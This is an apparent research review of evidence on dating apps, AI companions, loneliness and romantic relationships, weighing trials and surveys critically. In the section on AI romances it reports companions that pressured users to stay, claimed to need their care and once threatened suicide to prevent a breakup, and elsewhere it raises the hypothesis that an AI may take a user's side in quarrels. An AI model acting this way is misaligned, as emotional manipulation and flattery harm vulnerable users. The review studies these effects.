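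In the desktop era, 1% more online dating led to 0.5% more divorces and had no clear effect on marriages. In the mobile era, 1% more online dating led to 0.40% fewer marriages and 0.33% fewer divorces. If this held for larger changes, a county where online dating grew by 10% would have about 4% fewer marriages.

Ershov and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how people search for a partner. When looking at another profile takes almost no effort, people keep looking, so each user is less likely to settle on a match. Websites gave people detailed information to help them choose, whereas apps combine easy searching with photographs, which provide less information. App use also reduced gonorrhoea rates in the average county, possibly because people were going on fewer dates in person.

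Some groups did better. Among younger users, desktop dating sites raised marriage rates without raising divorce, which fits Bellou's finding about broadband. In the mobile era, apps aimed at gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people increased marriages. These users may have few potential partners nearby and might not meet anyone without an app.

The main difficulty is that a county with many single people will have both more dating-app use and fewer weddings. To address this, Ershov and colleagues predicted each county's use from use in counties 20 to 100 km away, since an app becomes more useful as more people nearby join it. When they used randomly chosen counties instead, the effect disappeared, which makes a statistical fluke less likely. But neighbouring counties share economies and cultures, and a regional downturn could make people both postpone weddings and spend more time on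 apps.

The Tinder study, *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026), has a stronger design. It uses surveys of about 1.1 million students at 500 American colleges between 2008 and 2019. Tinder first promoted itself through fraternities and sororities, so the study compares their members with other students at the same college in the same term, before and after the app's full launch. Relative to other students, members' average number of sexual partners in a year rose by 0.22 after the launch, and the share who had had sex in that year rose by 3.1 percentage points. Members became no more likely to be living with a partner, and had neither more nor fewer relationship problems.

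The gains were uneven, especially among men, a few of whom had many partners. Reports of sexual assault rose by 2 percentage points from an average of 8.7%. Yet members' mental health improved slightly, particularly among women. By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook's spread across American campuses found that it harmed students' mental health. Both social platforms were aimed at students, so how a product uses people's attention seems to matter at least as much as the amount it takes.

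The finding about lasting couples had one exception. At colleges with many fraternities and sororities, students outside them became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. This result is less certain because it compares different colleges rather than students at the same one. Students rarely live with a partner or marry, so the study can't show what the same people did at 30.

Rosenfeld, who followed a national sample of American couples from 2009 to 2015, reached a more favourable conclusion about online dating. Couples who had met online were no more likely to break up than others, and heterosexual couples who had met through online dating married sooner. He does not claim that online dating caused this, since people who are ready to marry may be more likely to join a dating site.

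Rosenfeld's results are compatible with those of Ershov and colleagues because the two studies looked at different people. Rosenfeld followed people who already had a partner, while county marriage rates also reflect people who used dating apps without finding one. Dating apps could therefore produce good marriages while reducing the number of people who marry.

*What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?* (Follett, 2026) argues that fewer couples would form if phones and apps disappeared, because more than half of new American couples met online in 2021. But that share doesn't show how many of these people would have found a partner anyway. As online dating grew, fewer couples met through friends and family, so apps replaced at least some introductions that would have happened without them. Follett also notes that teenage dating began to decline in the early 1990s. Smartphones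 came much later, so they can't have started the decline, though they may have added to it.

### What is different about a companion

A companion takes up time, as a phone does, but it also offers affection. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo suggest that digital products can replace some of what relationships provide, such as stimulation, background company and the feeling that someone values you. They cannot replace practical help, physical closeness, shared financial risk or having children. A game or a social media feed provides only some of the first group of benefits. A companion that remembers a user's bad week and asks how the meeting went provides much more of them, so it could make staying single more appealing than earlier screens did. People who want a partner to help raise a child or split the rent still have as much reason to look for one as before.

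Büyükeren and colleagues suspect that female students' mental health improved because Tinder brought them more romantic attention. If attention from a chatbot also raises confidence, it might make a shy user more willing to ask someone out. Or it might satisfy their wish for affection, so that they don't try. We can't tell from the earlier studies which is more common, because on Tinder the attention came from people the students could go on to meet.

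Companions also spread differently from social media and dating apps, which become more useful as other people join and can change the social lives of people who don't use them. A companion works just as well if nobody else in town has one. While few people use companions, most of the effect should therefore fall on users and the people they might have dated. That could change if enough people used companions to shrink the pool of people looking for a partner.

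Finally, unlike a phone, a companion can coach people by helping them practise a difficult conversation or work out why their last three dates went badly. Some dating companies already use AI more narrowly. According to Follett, Bumble gives users feedback on their profiles, and Facebook Dating has an assistant that helps improve them. The Tinder study is a reason not to expect too much from such help, since Tinder made partners easier to find but students still formed few, if any, additional lasting couples. Coaching may do more for marriage if it helps people with what comes after the first date, such as admitting a mistake or deciding whether to move in together.

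## What trials show about loneliness and social contact

Researchers have also tested chatbots directly, by comparing people asked to talk to one with people who did something else. The results look contradictory. One team reports that a chatbot relieves loneliness, others found that it made no difference, and the team that ran the largest trial found that it made people lonelier.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared the chatbot with, how long they followed people, and whether they assigned the chatbot or let people choose it. If a man feels less lonely after half an hour with an AI companion, a crossword might have helped him just as much, and only a comparison group can show whether that is likely. He may be as lonely as before within days, which a one-day study would miss. And if he opens the app only on his loneliest evenings, he will use it most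 when he is loneliest even if it has no effect on his loneliness. Assigning use at random solves this last problem because the groups start out about equally lonely on average.

### Relief after a conversation

The best-known evidence in favour of companions comes from a series of studies by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat. Afterwards they felt significantly less lonely, and the improvement was similar to that from talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*

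The researchers also tried less pleasant chatbots. One told to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect. People therefore felt better because of something about the warmth of the conversation, not merely because they had taken part in a study or spent 15 minutes typing.

In another study, people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie paused before replying, as a person would, and remembered the last 40 messages. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary from a Thai business school, reports that the daily chats eased loneliness throughout the week and helped the loneliest people most, but that the effect was temporary unless people kept talking to it. The chats helped more than people had expected.

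These studies are good evidence that a warm chatbot can comfort someone for a while, but a week is too short to show whether it changes how many friends they see or how lonely they feel in general.

### Two or three weeks of daily use

A trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia (UBC) lasted twice as long and used more demanding comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Every day for two weeks, one group chatted with Sam, an AI friend designed to listen, validate feelings and check in, another texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

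Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who chatted with Sam did no better than those who kept a journal, although they were in a less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers were after writing. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

New students' loneliness may change as they settle in, whatever the researchers ask them to do. Without the journal group, any improvement among Sam's users could have looked like an effect of the chatbot. The human group shows that two weeks of short text messages can reduce loneliness, so the format of the trial doesn't explain why Sam failed to reduce it.

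Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy in its messages doesn't explain the result either. But students were more likely to respond with empathy when texting a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. The trial didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to pair some students with a person who never needed support.

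In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. 155 people finished. Both activities were solitary and involved words on a screen, so any difference between the groups should have come from the conversation itself.

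The researchers found no difference between Replika users and word-game players in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks. After the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. This is some evidence against the worry that an AI companion quickly satisfies people's desire for company.

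Some participants thought Replika had helped their relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say so, but their social health scores had changed no more than other participants' scores. Users' opinions of a companion's social benefits may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Most people who try a companion at a researcher's request do not seem to get hooked.

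### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of result that are easy to confuse.

Researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so these comparisons can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

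People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the measured outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result is no better than a survey at separating cause from selection. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, she may talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night and report more loneliness on day 28, even if the chatbot did not contribute to her loneliness. Heavier use may cause some of the difference, but the trial can't show how much.

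The trial also lost many participants. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same data, reports that 2,539 people enrolled. Some left, and the researchers excluded others who missed too many daily tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. The 981 who remained are probably more diligent than most people and more willing to talk to a chatbot.

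Shi and colleagues did find one effect of the assigned topics. Among people told to discuss personal matters, the share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 83% to 72% (they could pick both). Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. A month of personal chats therefore shifted some people's preferences towards AI without making them detectably lonelier than people who had discussed other things. The researchers did not track whether they later confided in their friends less.

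A British trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship. According to Zhao and colleagues, it also found limited evidence of changes in well-being over four weeks.

### The French trial

The largest trial had a comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI study lacked. In early 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

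People assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. On average, they still rated the conversations as pleasant.

The data on dinners eaten alone make the result more convincing. People who suspect that a study is about the harms of AI might exaggerate how gloomy they feel, but they are less likely to misremember how many times they ate alone last week.

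A very large trial can detect very small effects, however. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for their trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores are spread. A rise of 0.06 SD would make someone of average loneliness lonelier than about 52% of people instead of 50%. The trial's size makes the direction of the effect more certain, but doesn't mean the effect was large.

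The main analysis compares everyone assigned to talk to AI, including those who skipped conversations, with everyone in the control group. This is the fairest comparison, since people who follow instructions may differ from those who don't. But it probably understates the effect on people who talked to AI every day.

The cause of the harm is harder to identify. Participants were asked to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, so the treatment combined using AI with thinking about their own lives every day. In their plan, the researchers anticipated that this could encourage rumination (going over problems without resolving them), and that AI might take a user's side in a quarrel and make the quarrel harder to resolve. Fréget told Osmonbekov that either could leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

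A third group that wrote about personal matters without AI would have helped distinguish these explanations. The journal group in the UBC trial is the nearest equivalent, and its members were in a worse mood after writing than the chatbot users were after chatting. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI is worse than reflecting alone. But the journal group wrote only one sentence a day, which gave them little opportunity to ruminate, and the UBC trial was much smaller.

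### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in the summer of 2026, taking AI assistants away from people who already used them. Their 625 American participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. The researchers paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Because both groups had agreed to go without AI, they are easier to compare than a group that volunteered for a two-week ban and a group that gave up nothing.

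Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, though the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The two-week group also had 0.18 SD more in-person interactions and felt better supported. Their time spent socializing rose relative to the other group's over the two weeks, but the average difference was not statistically clear. They worked about as many hours as before. Among the 442 people who answered a final survey two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely.

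In about one in 13 written answers, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as a recipe. Others described seeking out more company or feeling less distracted during conversations. But the ban had no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

The heaviest AI users did not benefit most from stopping, though they should have if AI displaced human contact mainly by taking up time. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, which suggests that the habit of asking AI first may matter more than the minutes spent on it. The earlier estimate based on time diaries would not capture this effect, because a two-minute question can replace a half-hour phone call.

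Differences in dropout and expectations could have made the benefit look larger than it was. By the end of the ban, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. The benefit would be overstated if the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed. The researchers got similar results when they corrected for differences between people who stayed and people who left, but they could correct only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and those who had given it up for two weeks may have expected their social lives to improve.

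The trial provides little evidence about people who are attached to a companion. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. They also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many people who had fallen in love with a chatbot.

### Why small trials can miss an effect

The French trial does not necessarily contradict the smaller ones that found no effect on loneliness. If one group has n₁ people and the other n₂, a simple comparison of their final scores will detect a true difference four times out of five only if it is at least this large:

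d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here d is the difference in SDs. The table shows the formula's result for each trial, using the French researchers' planned numbers and assuming equal group sizes in the UBC and MIT trials.

| Trial | People in the two groups | Smallest reliably detectable difference | Effect found on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 and 77 | 0.45 SD | None, companion against word games |
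| UBC Psychology | 99 and 99 | 0.40 SD | None, chatbot against journal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 263 and 237 | 0.25 SD | Lower after two weeks without AI |
| Fang and colleagues | 327 and 327 | 0.22 SD | None, one conversation topic against another |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4,000 and 4,000 | 0.06 SD | Higher with daily personal chats |

Researchers can detect smaller differences by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start. If people's scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment cuts the smallest difference a trial can detect by 40%. Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.10 SD because they made this adjustment and surveyed people several times. Even with a 40% cut, the two smallest trials would usually miss an effect of that size.

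The small trials are therefore weak evidence that companions do no harm, but better evidence against very large effects in either direction. If three weeks with Replika had lowered or raised loneliness by half a standard deviation, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have detected it. The most plausible reading of all five trials is that, for adults who do not already rely on a companion, a few weeks of daily use increases loneliness slightly or leaves it unchanged.

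### Whether people chose the chatbot

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but it also gives chatbots to people who would never have opened one. These people may respond differently from those who choose to download a companion.

Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Among people who had wanted AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy than those who got a stranger. Among people who had wanted a human, AI had no clear advantage in enjoyment or empathy, though those who got it were somewhat more satisfied.

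The AI was equally empathetic towards both groups, as rated by another AI model. The difference lay mainly in how people received its replies. Those who chose AI had expected a human to be much more judgmental, so the chatbot may have offered them a nonjudgmental response that they didn't expect from a stranger.

Trials that assign chatbots may therefore underestimate the comfort that willing users get. They may also underestimate the harm, because someone who loves a companion can talk to it for three hours a night, far more than the five or ten minutes a day in most of these trials. The experiments by Shi and colleagues can't show which underestimate is larger, because they measured the quality of a conversation, not loneliness a month later.

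The conversation also affected people's preference for AI. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose it over a human stranger for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted to talk to a human. Someone who turns to a chatbot because no friend is awake at 2 a.m. may start to prefer it even when friends are available.

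### Studies of people who already use companions

Studies without random assignment can follow committed users for longer, but their results are harder to interpret because people choose for themselves whether and how much to use a companion. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users introduced earlier. Among people with small social networks, intense use was associated with lower well-being. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

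Heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well. Selection could explain these links because this was a single survey, so the word "worsen" in the headline overstates the evidence.

The researchers then followed some of these users over time in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. People tended to keep using chatbots. Those who used them more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, even after accounting for how much they already did so. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

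People who used chatbots 1 SD more intensively at the follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each 1 SD less time with others went with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Both links were weak. Multiplied together, they imply that 1 SD more intensive use went with only about 0.02 SD lower well-being through less time with others. Chatbot use at the start also had no clear direct link with well-being a year later.

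Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't establish which changed first. A man whose friends move away might see fewer people, become unhappy and then spend more time on Character.AI. The results fit this sequence as well as they fit displacement.

Another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, found evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that chatbot use increases loneliness, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness depended on the measure. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated on a single-question measure. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection,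 but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in people's Reddit posts after they started using an AI companion with changes in posts by similar people who had not. Companion users began to express more emotion and to write more about other people, but their posts also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

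This is called a quasi-experiment, because the researchers imitate random assignment by matching people on their earlier behaviour. The matching can't account for events people didn't post about. Someone who turned to a companion the week after a bereavement might have written more about loneliness anyway. Public posts are also an imperfect guide to how people feel, since talking to a companion could make someone more willing to admit to loneliness they already had.

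### Why comfort may not add up

Chatting with a chatbot can improve someone's mood without making them less lonely weeks later. In the UBC trial, students were in a better mood after their chats, but after two weeks they were as lonely as the journal writers.

One reason is that relief fades. Suppose a daily chat with a companion lowers a woman's loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the relief halves every hour. Averaged over a 16-hour day, her loneliness falls by less than 1 point. A researcher who asks her right after a chat will find a large benefit, but one who asks about her whole month may find almost none. If the chats also lead her to see friends less, and this makes her 1 point lonelier all day, she will be slightly lonelier overall despite the temporary relief from each chat.

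Loneliness scales also measure more than mood. A student who has just had a kind conversation with Sam may feel calmer but still answer truthfully that she often lacks companionship. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt heard by a warm chatbot. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. Both could be true, since feeling heard might improve someone's evening without convincing them that they have a friend.

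The trials cannot yet show how much each explanation matters. To find out, researchers could ask people about their loneliness several times a day for a month, including long after each chat, and record whom they saw.

### People with no one else to talk to

The case for companions is strongest for people who have little human contact to lose. Consider a widow of 85 who can't leave her flat and whose closest friends have died. If she talks to a companion for an hour in the evening, she probably gives up an hour of television, so the companion only has to be better for her than being alone. Even if it eases her loneliness only until bedtime, that is worth having, and she can talk to it again the next day.

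None of the month-long trials focused on people like her. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, pointed out that university students have many chances to meet others, and said companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. The finding that lonelier people benefited more from a week with Jessie supports this. So does a pilot programme in New York, described by Osmonbekov, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that such relief is "not nothing", though it can't replace the richness of human relationships.

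But people often join a loneliness programme when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later without any help. This pattern, called regression to the mean, can also make the loneliest participants seem to benefit most. A fall in loneliness is convincing only if it is larger than the fall among similar people who did not get the chatbot.

Someone with one remaining friend, unlike someone with none, still has a close relationship to lose. They may also have more to lose than someone with twenty friends, because a few missed visits could end their only close relationship. The Character.AI survey gives some reason for concern about people with few friends, though selection could explain its results.

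Lonely people can often be given human contact instead of an AI companion. The UBC researchers paired students who had never met and asked them to text each other. Arranging human contact would be harder for people who are housebound, have dementia or are awake at 3 a.m., and an AI companion is most likely to help these people. The most useful trial would offer isolated people an AI companion, regular calls from a volunteer or neither for at least six months, and would measure their loneliness and count their visits and phone calls.

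## What is known about companion use, dating and couples

No published trial seems to have counted how many dates people go on after using an AI companion, or whether they find or keep a partner. The evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about romantic chatbots and contrasts them with AI therapy, which researchers have tested in randomized trials. In the closest trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether three weeks with Replika had affected their relationships with others, but three weeks is too short to learn whether single users find partners.

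### Companion use within couples

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner. Married people were more likely to say this than people who were dating. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in an earlier survey by Willoughby's team, people in committed relationships were also more likely than single people to use romantic chatbots. Companions may therefore affect existing couples as well as people's chances of finding a partner.

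The 15% estimate is rough. Respondents came from online survey panels, and 15% of them identified as completely or mostly homosexual, far more than in most national surveys. A few careless respondents can also make a rare behaviour look common, though the team removed people who failed attention checks.

Two institutes that openly promote marriage published the survey. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University aims to strengthen "family, religion, and constitutional government", and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life. Willoughby and colleagues call AI romance "counterfeit" and advise against calling it a relationship, but their numbers can be judged separately from this language. They also reported that regular companion users were more satisfied with their human relationships, a result that does not suit their position.

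Among people who often used a companion, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware. One in seven young adults with a partner use companions often, whether secretly or not, but Deseret News reported this as the share who had a secret AI romance. If 30% of them hide it completely, between 4% and 5% of young adults with a partner do so, or about 8% if partial secrecy is included.

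Half of regular users expected their partner to react well to finding out about their companion use. But among those who had not told their partner everything, 52% expected disapproval and 69% said it was important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use. The two results are compatible if people who expect approval are more likely to have told their partner already. Willoughby told Deseret News that users tend not to think of their use as cheating but would not want a partner to read the transcript.

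### How to read the 46%

About 220 respondents (9%) often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI companion. Willoughby and colleagues compared their relationships with those of everyone else, including occasional users, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. The table shows the predicted share of each group with a high score.

| High score for | Everyone else | Regular users | Difference in percentage points | Difference in odds |
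|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 | +36% |
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 | −46% |
| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 | −40% |

Willoughby and colleagues write that regular use lowered the "likelihood" of a stable relationship by 46%, but their own figures show that this is a difference in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds of a stable relationship were 0.39 (28.2 ÷ 71.8) for regular users, a little over half the 0.74 (42.4 ÷ 57.6) for everyone else.

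The share of people in highly stable relationships is 14 percentage points lower among regular users, or about a third lower. If the 46% reduction applied to the share rather than the odds, 23% of regular users would have a highly stable relationship, not 28%. The same difference in odds can mean a different relative difference in the share for another group. If 70% of non-users were in stable couples, 46% lower odds would mean that about 56% of users were, which is a fifth lower.

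The team calculated the stability score from three survey questions and did not follow anyone over time. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a couple broke up, and the survey can't show that users are more likely to separate or divorce, although its summary suggests that they are.

Regular users reported higher satisfaction only with physical intimacy. They also had sex with their partner slightly more often, masturbated more and watched more pornography. Willoughby and colleagues suspect a "fragile satisfaction", in which a companion makes people feel better and lets them avoid difficult conversations. A simpler possibility is that people with a strong interest in sex do more of all these things, including erotic chat.

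### Why users' relationships might look less stable

Companions could harm couples, because someone who gets patient attention from a chatbot every night may start to find a tired partner disappointing. *Secret Soulmates* reports in its main text that 60% of frequent users wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, but its summary gives 50% for users, with no explanation of the difference. People who were already unhappy with their partner might also say this.

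People in unhappy relationships may also seek out companions. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes a woman who asked a chatbot for workout advice, began telling it about her unhappy marriage and eventually held a wedding ceremony with it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a student turned to Character.AI when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her.

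Or something else, such as depression, could both strain a relationship and make a companion appealing. Dolan reports that users of romantic chatbots scored slightly higher on depression in the earlier survey. Willoughby and colleagues' *Secret Soulmates* did not adjust for depression or for how long couples had been together.

Moderate selection could explain the whole difference in stability. Given the figures in the table, it would be enough if 11% of people in less stable relationships became regular users, compared with 6% of people in highly stable ones. Selection could even hide a benefit. If people turn to a companion when their relationship is in trouble, as they might turn to a counsellor, users will have worse relationships on average even if the companion helps them. In the survey, 68% of companion users believed that companions enhanced their human relationships. Willoughby and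 colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether companion use or relationship instability came first.

Lost time is unlikely to be the main problem for a typical user. In the earlier survey, people who chatted with romantic AI did so for about 50 minutes a week on average. If 19% to 31% of that time came out of socializing, the range estimated from time diaries, they would lose only 10 to 15 minutes of socializing a week. Heavy users would lose more. For most couples, secrecy and unflattering comparisons seem more likely to do damage than the lost time.

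In Pew's survey of US adults, 35% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, 6% said they helped and 7% said they hurt, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help*. These answers cover every use of chatbots, not just companionship, and people can't know how their relationships would have gone without them.

### Interest in marriage

Dolan (2025), in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?*, reports on a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had had a romance with a virtual character in the past year. People who spent more time with their virtual partner felt closer to it and found the relationship more authentic, and those feelings were linked to less interest in marrying a real person, especially among men. But people who spent more time also enjoyed themselves more and felt more competent, and those feelings were linked to more favourable views of marriage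 and more confidence in being able to achieve it.

People who were deeply immersed in virtual romance were more likely to endorse traditional views of marriage, perhaps because romance games often tell conventional love stories. The researchers had expected these people to care less about social norms.

People who don't want to marry may be more likely to take up virtual romance, so the survey can't show that virtual romance changed anyone's mind about marriage. It also measured people's intentions to marry rather than whether they later married. The researchers recruited participants through players of romance games such as *Light and Night*, so many of the virtual partners were probably scripted characters. A chatbot that can discuss a user's day might create more closeness, more confidence or both than a scripted character does.

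### How AI romances begin, continue and end

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 about current or past romances with AI. Many had started because they were lonely, under pressure from exams or curious after seeing a TikTok video. One woman started after breaking up with a human boyfriend. They kept going because the companion was always available and required little effort. One woman's conversations grew from about two hours a day to the whole day. Another gave up video games and calls with friends so that she could text her companion every night.

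Some of these romances ended once the original need had passed. One man lost interest when his exams were over. The woman who had started hers after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* describes a participant who ended her AI relationship after starting one with a human. The companions don't seem to have kept these people from human company for long.

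Others found it hard to stop. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants broke up with their companion, and five of the seven went back. One said leaving felt lonely, and another compared being without her companion to taking drugs. Companions can also make leaving harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026), which also draws on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults, describes companions that coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and, in one case, threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

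Participants also described very different effects on their human relationships. The woman who gave up evening calls with friends later called her AI romance "a trial run". She said her companion's pep talks gave her the confidence to approach people at college, where she made many good friends. A survey taken during the romance would have shown her losing touch with people, but one taken a few months later would have shown her making friends.

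Another woman learned from her companion to tell a boyfriend when she was upset, instead of keeping it to herself until she exploded. But a third became less interested in talking to her boyfriend. One man began to compare people with Grok, which he saw as a perfect model, and noticed their faults more. A student who had never dated said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already had an ideal relationship with an AI. Her case shows that a companion could make someone care less about romance without making them less likely to marry.

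*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) offers one explanation for such differences. It draws on interviews with 30 members of a Chinese-language community who had romances with AI, and concludes that AI intensifies a user's existing emotional state. A confident person might become bolder, and a withdrawn person more withdrawn. If this is right, an average effect near zero could hide large effects in both directions, so studies would need to report results separately for people who start in different emotional states.

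These interviews can show what is possible but not how often it happens, because the researchers recruited mostly from online communities devoted to AI companions. Someone who tried a companion for a week and then met a boyfriend would probably not be in those communities, so the five returns out of seven breakups are not a reliable estimate of how many people go back.

### Practising dating and repairing relationships

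Petrova (2026) reports in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* that David Lafortune and colleagues in Montreal tested a chatbot as practice for dating. They recruited 32 heterosexual Canadian men who had been single for at least a year and were distressed about it. In one laboratory session of under two hours, each man chose a profile on an imitation dating app and exchanged messages with a chatbot called Marie.

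The conversation had three 15-minute stages. The men first made small talk, then shared their values, feelings and past romantic experiences. In the last stage, Marie showed no romantic interest, so the men could practise being rejected. A psychotherapist stayed in the room and talked with them between stages about any negative thoughts. The men felt more accepted and attractive during the first two stages, and less so after the rejection.

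Over the next three months, the men reported less loneliness, anxiety and sexual distress. Their hostility and their tendency to blame women for their romantic failures did not change. But the study had no control group, and the men had also spent part of an afternoon talking about their feelings with a sympathetic therapist. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement. The researchers plan to test whether practice with Marie improves encounters with real people.

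A trial of people with partners shows how misleading results can be without a control group. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem to two groups. One discussed the problem for 20 to 30 minutes with Amanda, a chatbot that acted as a relationship therapist. The other wrote about a recent disagreement, including how it would look to a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone.

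Amanda's users improved on nearly every measure, including relationship satisfaction and communication, and the gains lasted at least two weeks. The writers improved about as much overall. Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which one partner makes demands and the other withdraws, while the writers felt less distressed about their problem.

The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups could have come from the passage of time. The result is still encouraging for people who would talk to a chatbot but would never sit down to write. But they should not rely on Amanda in dangerous situations, because Vowels and colleagues excluded people who reported domestic violence, and the chatbot did not consistently recognize safety concerns in the remaining conversations.

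### Help with profiles and messages

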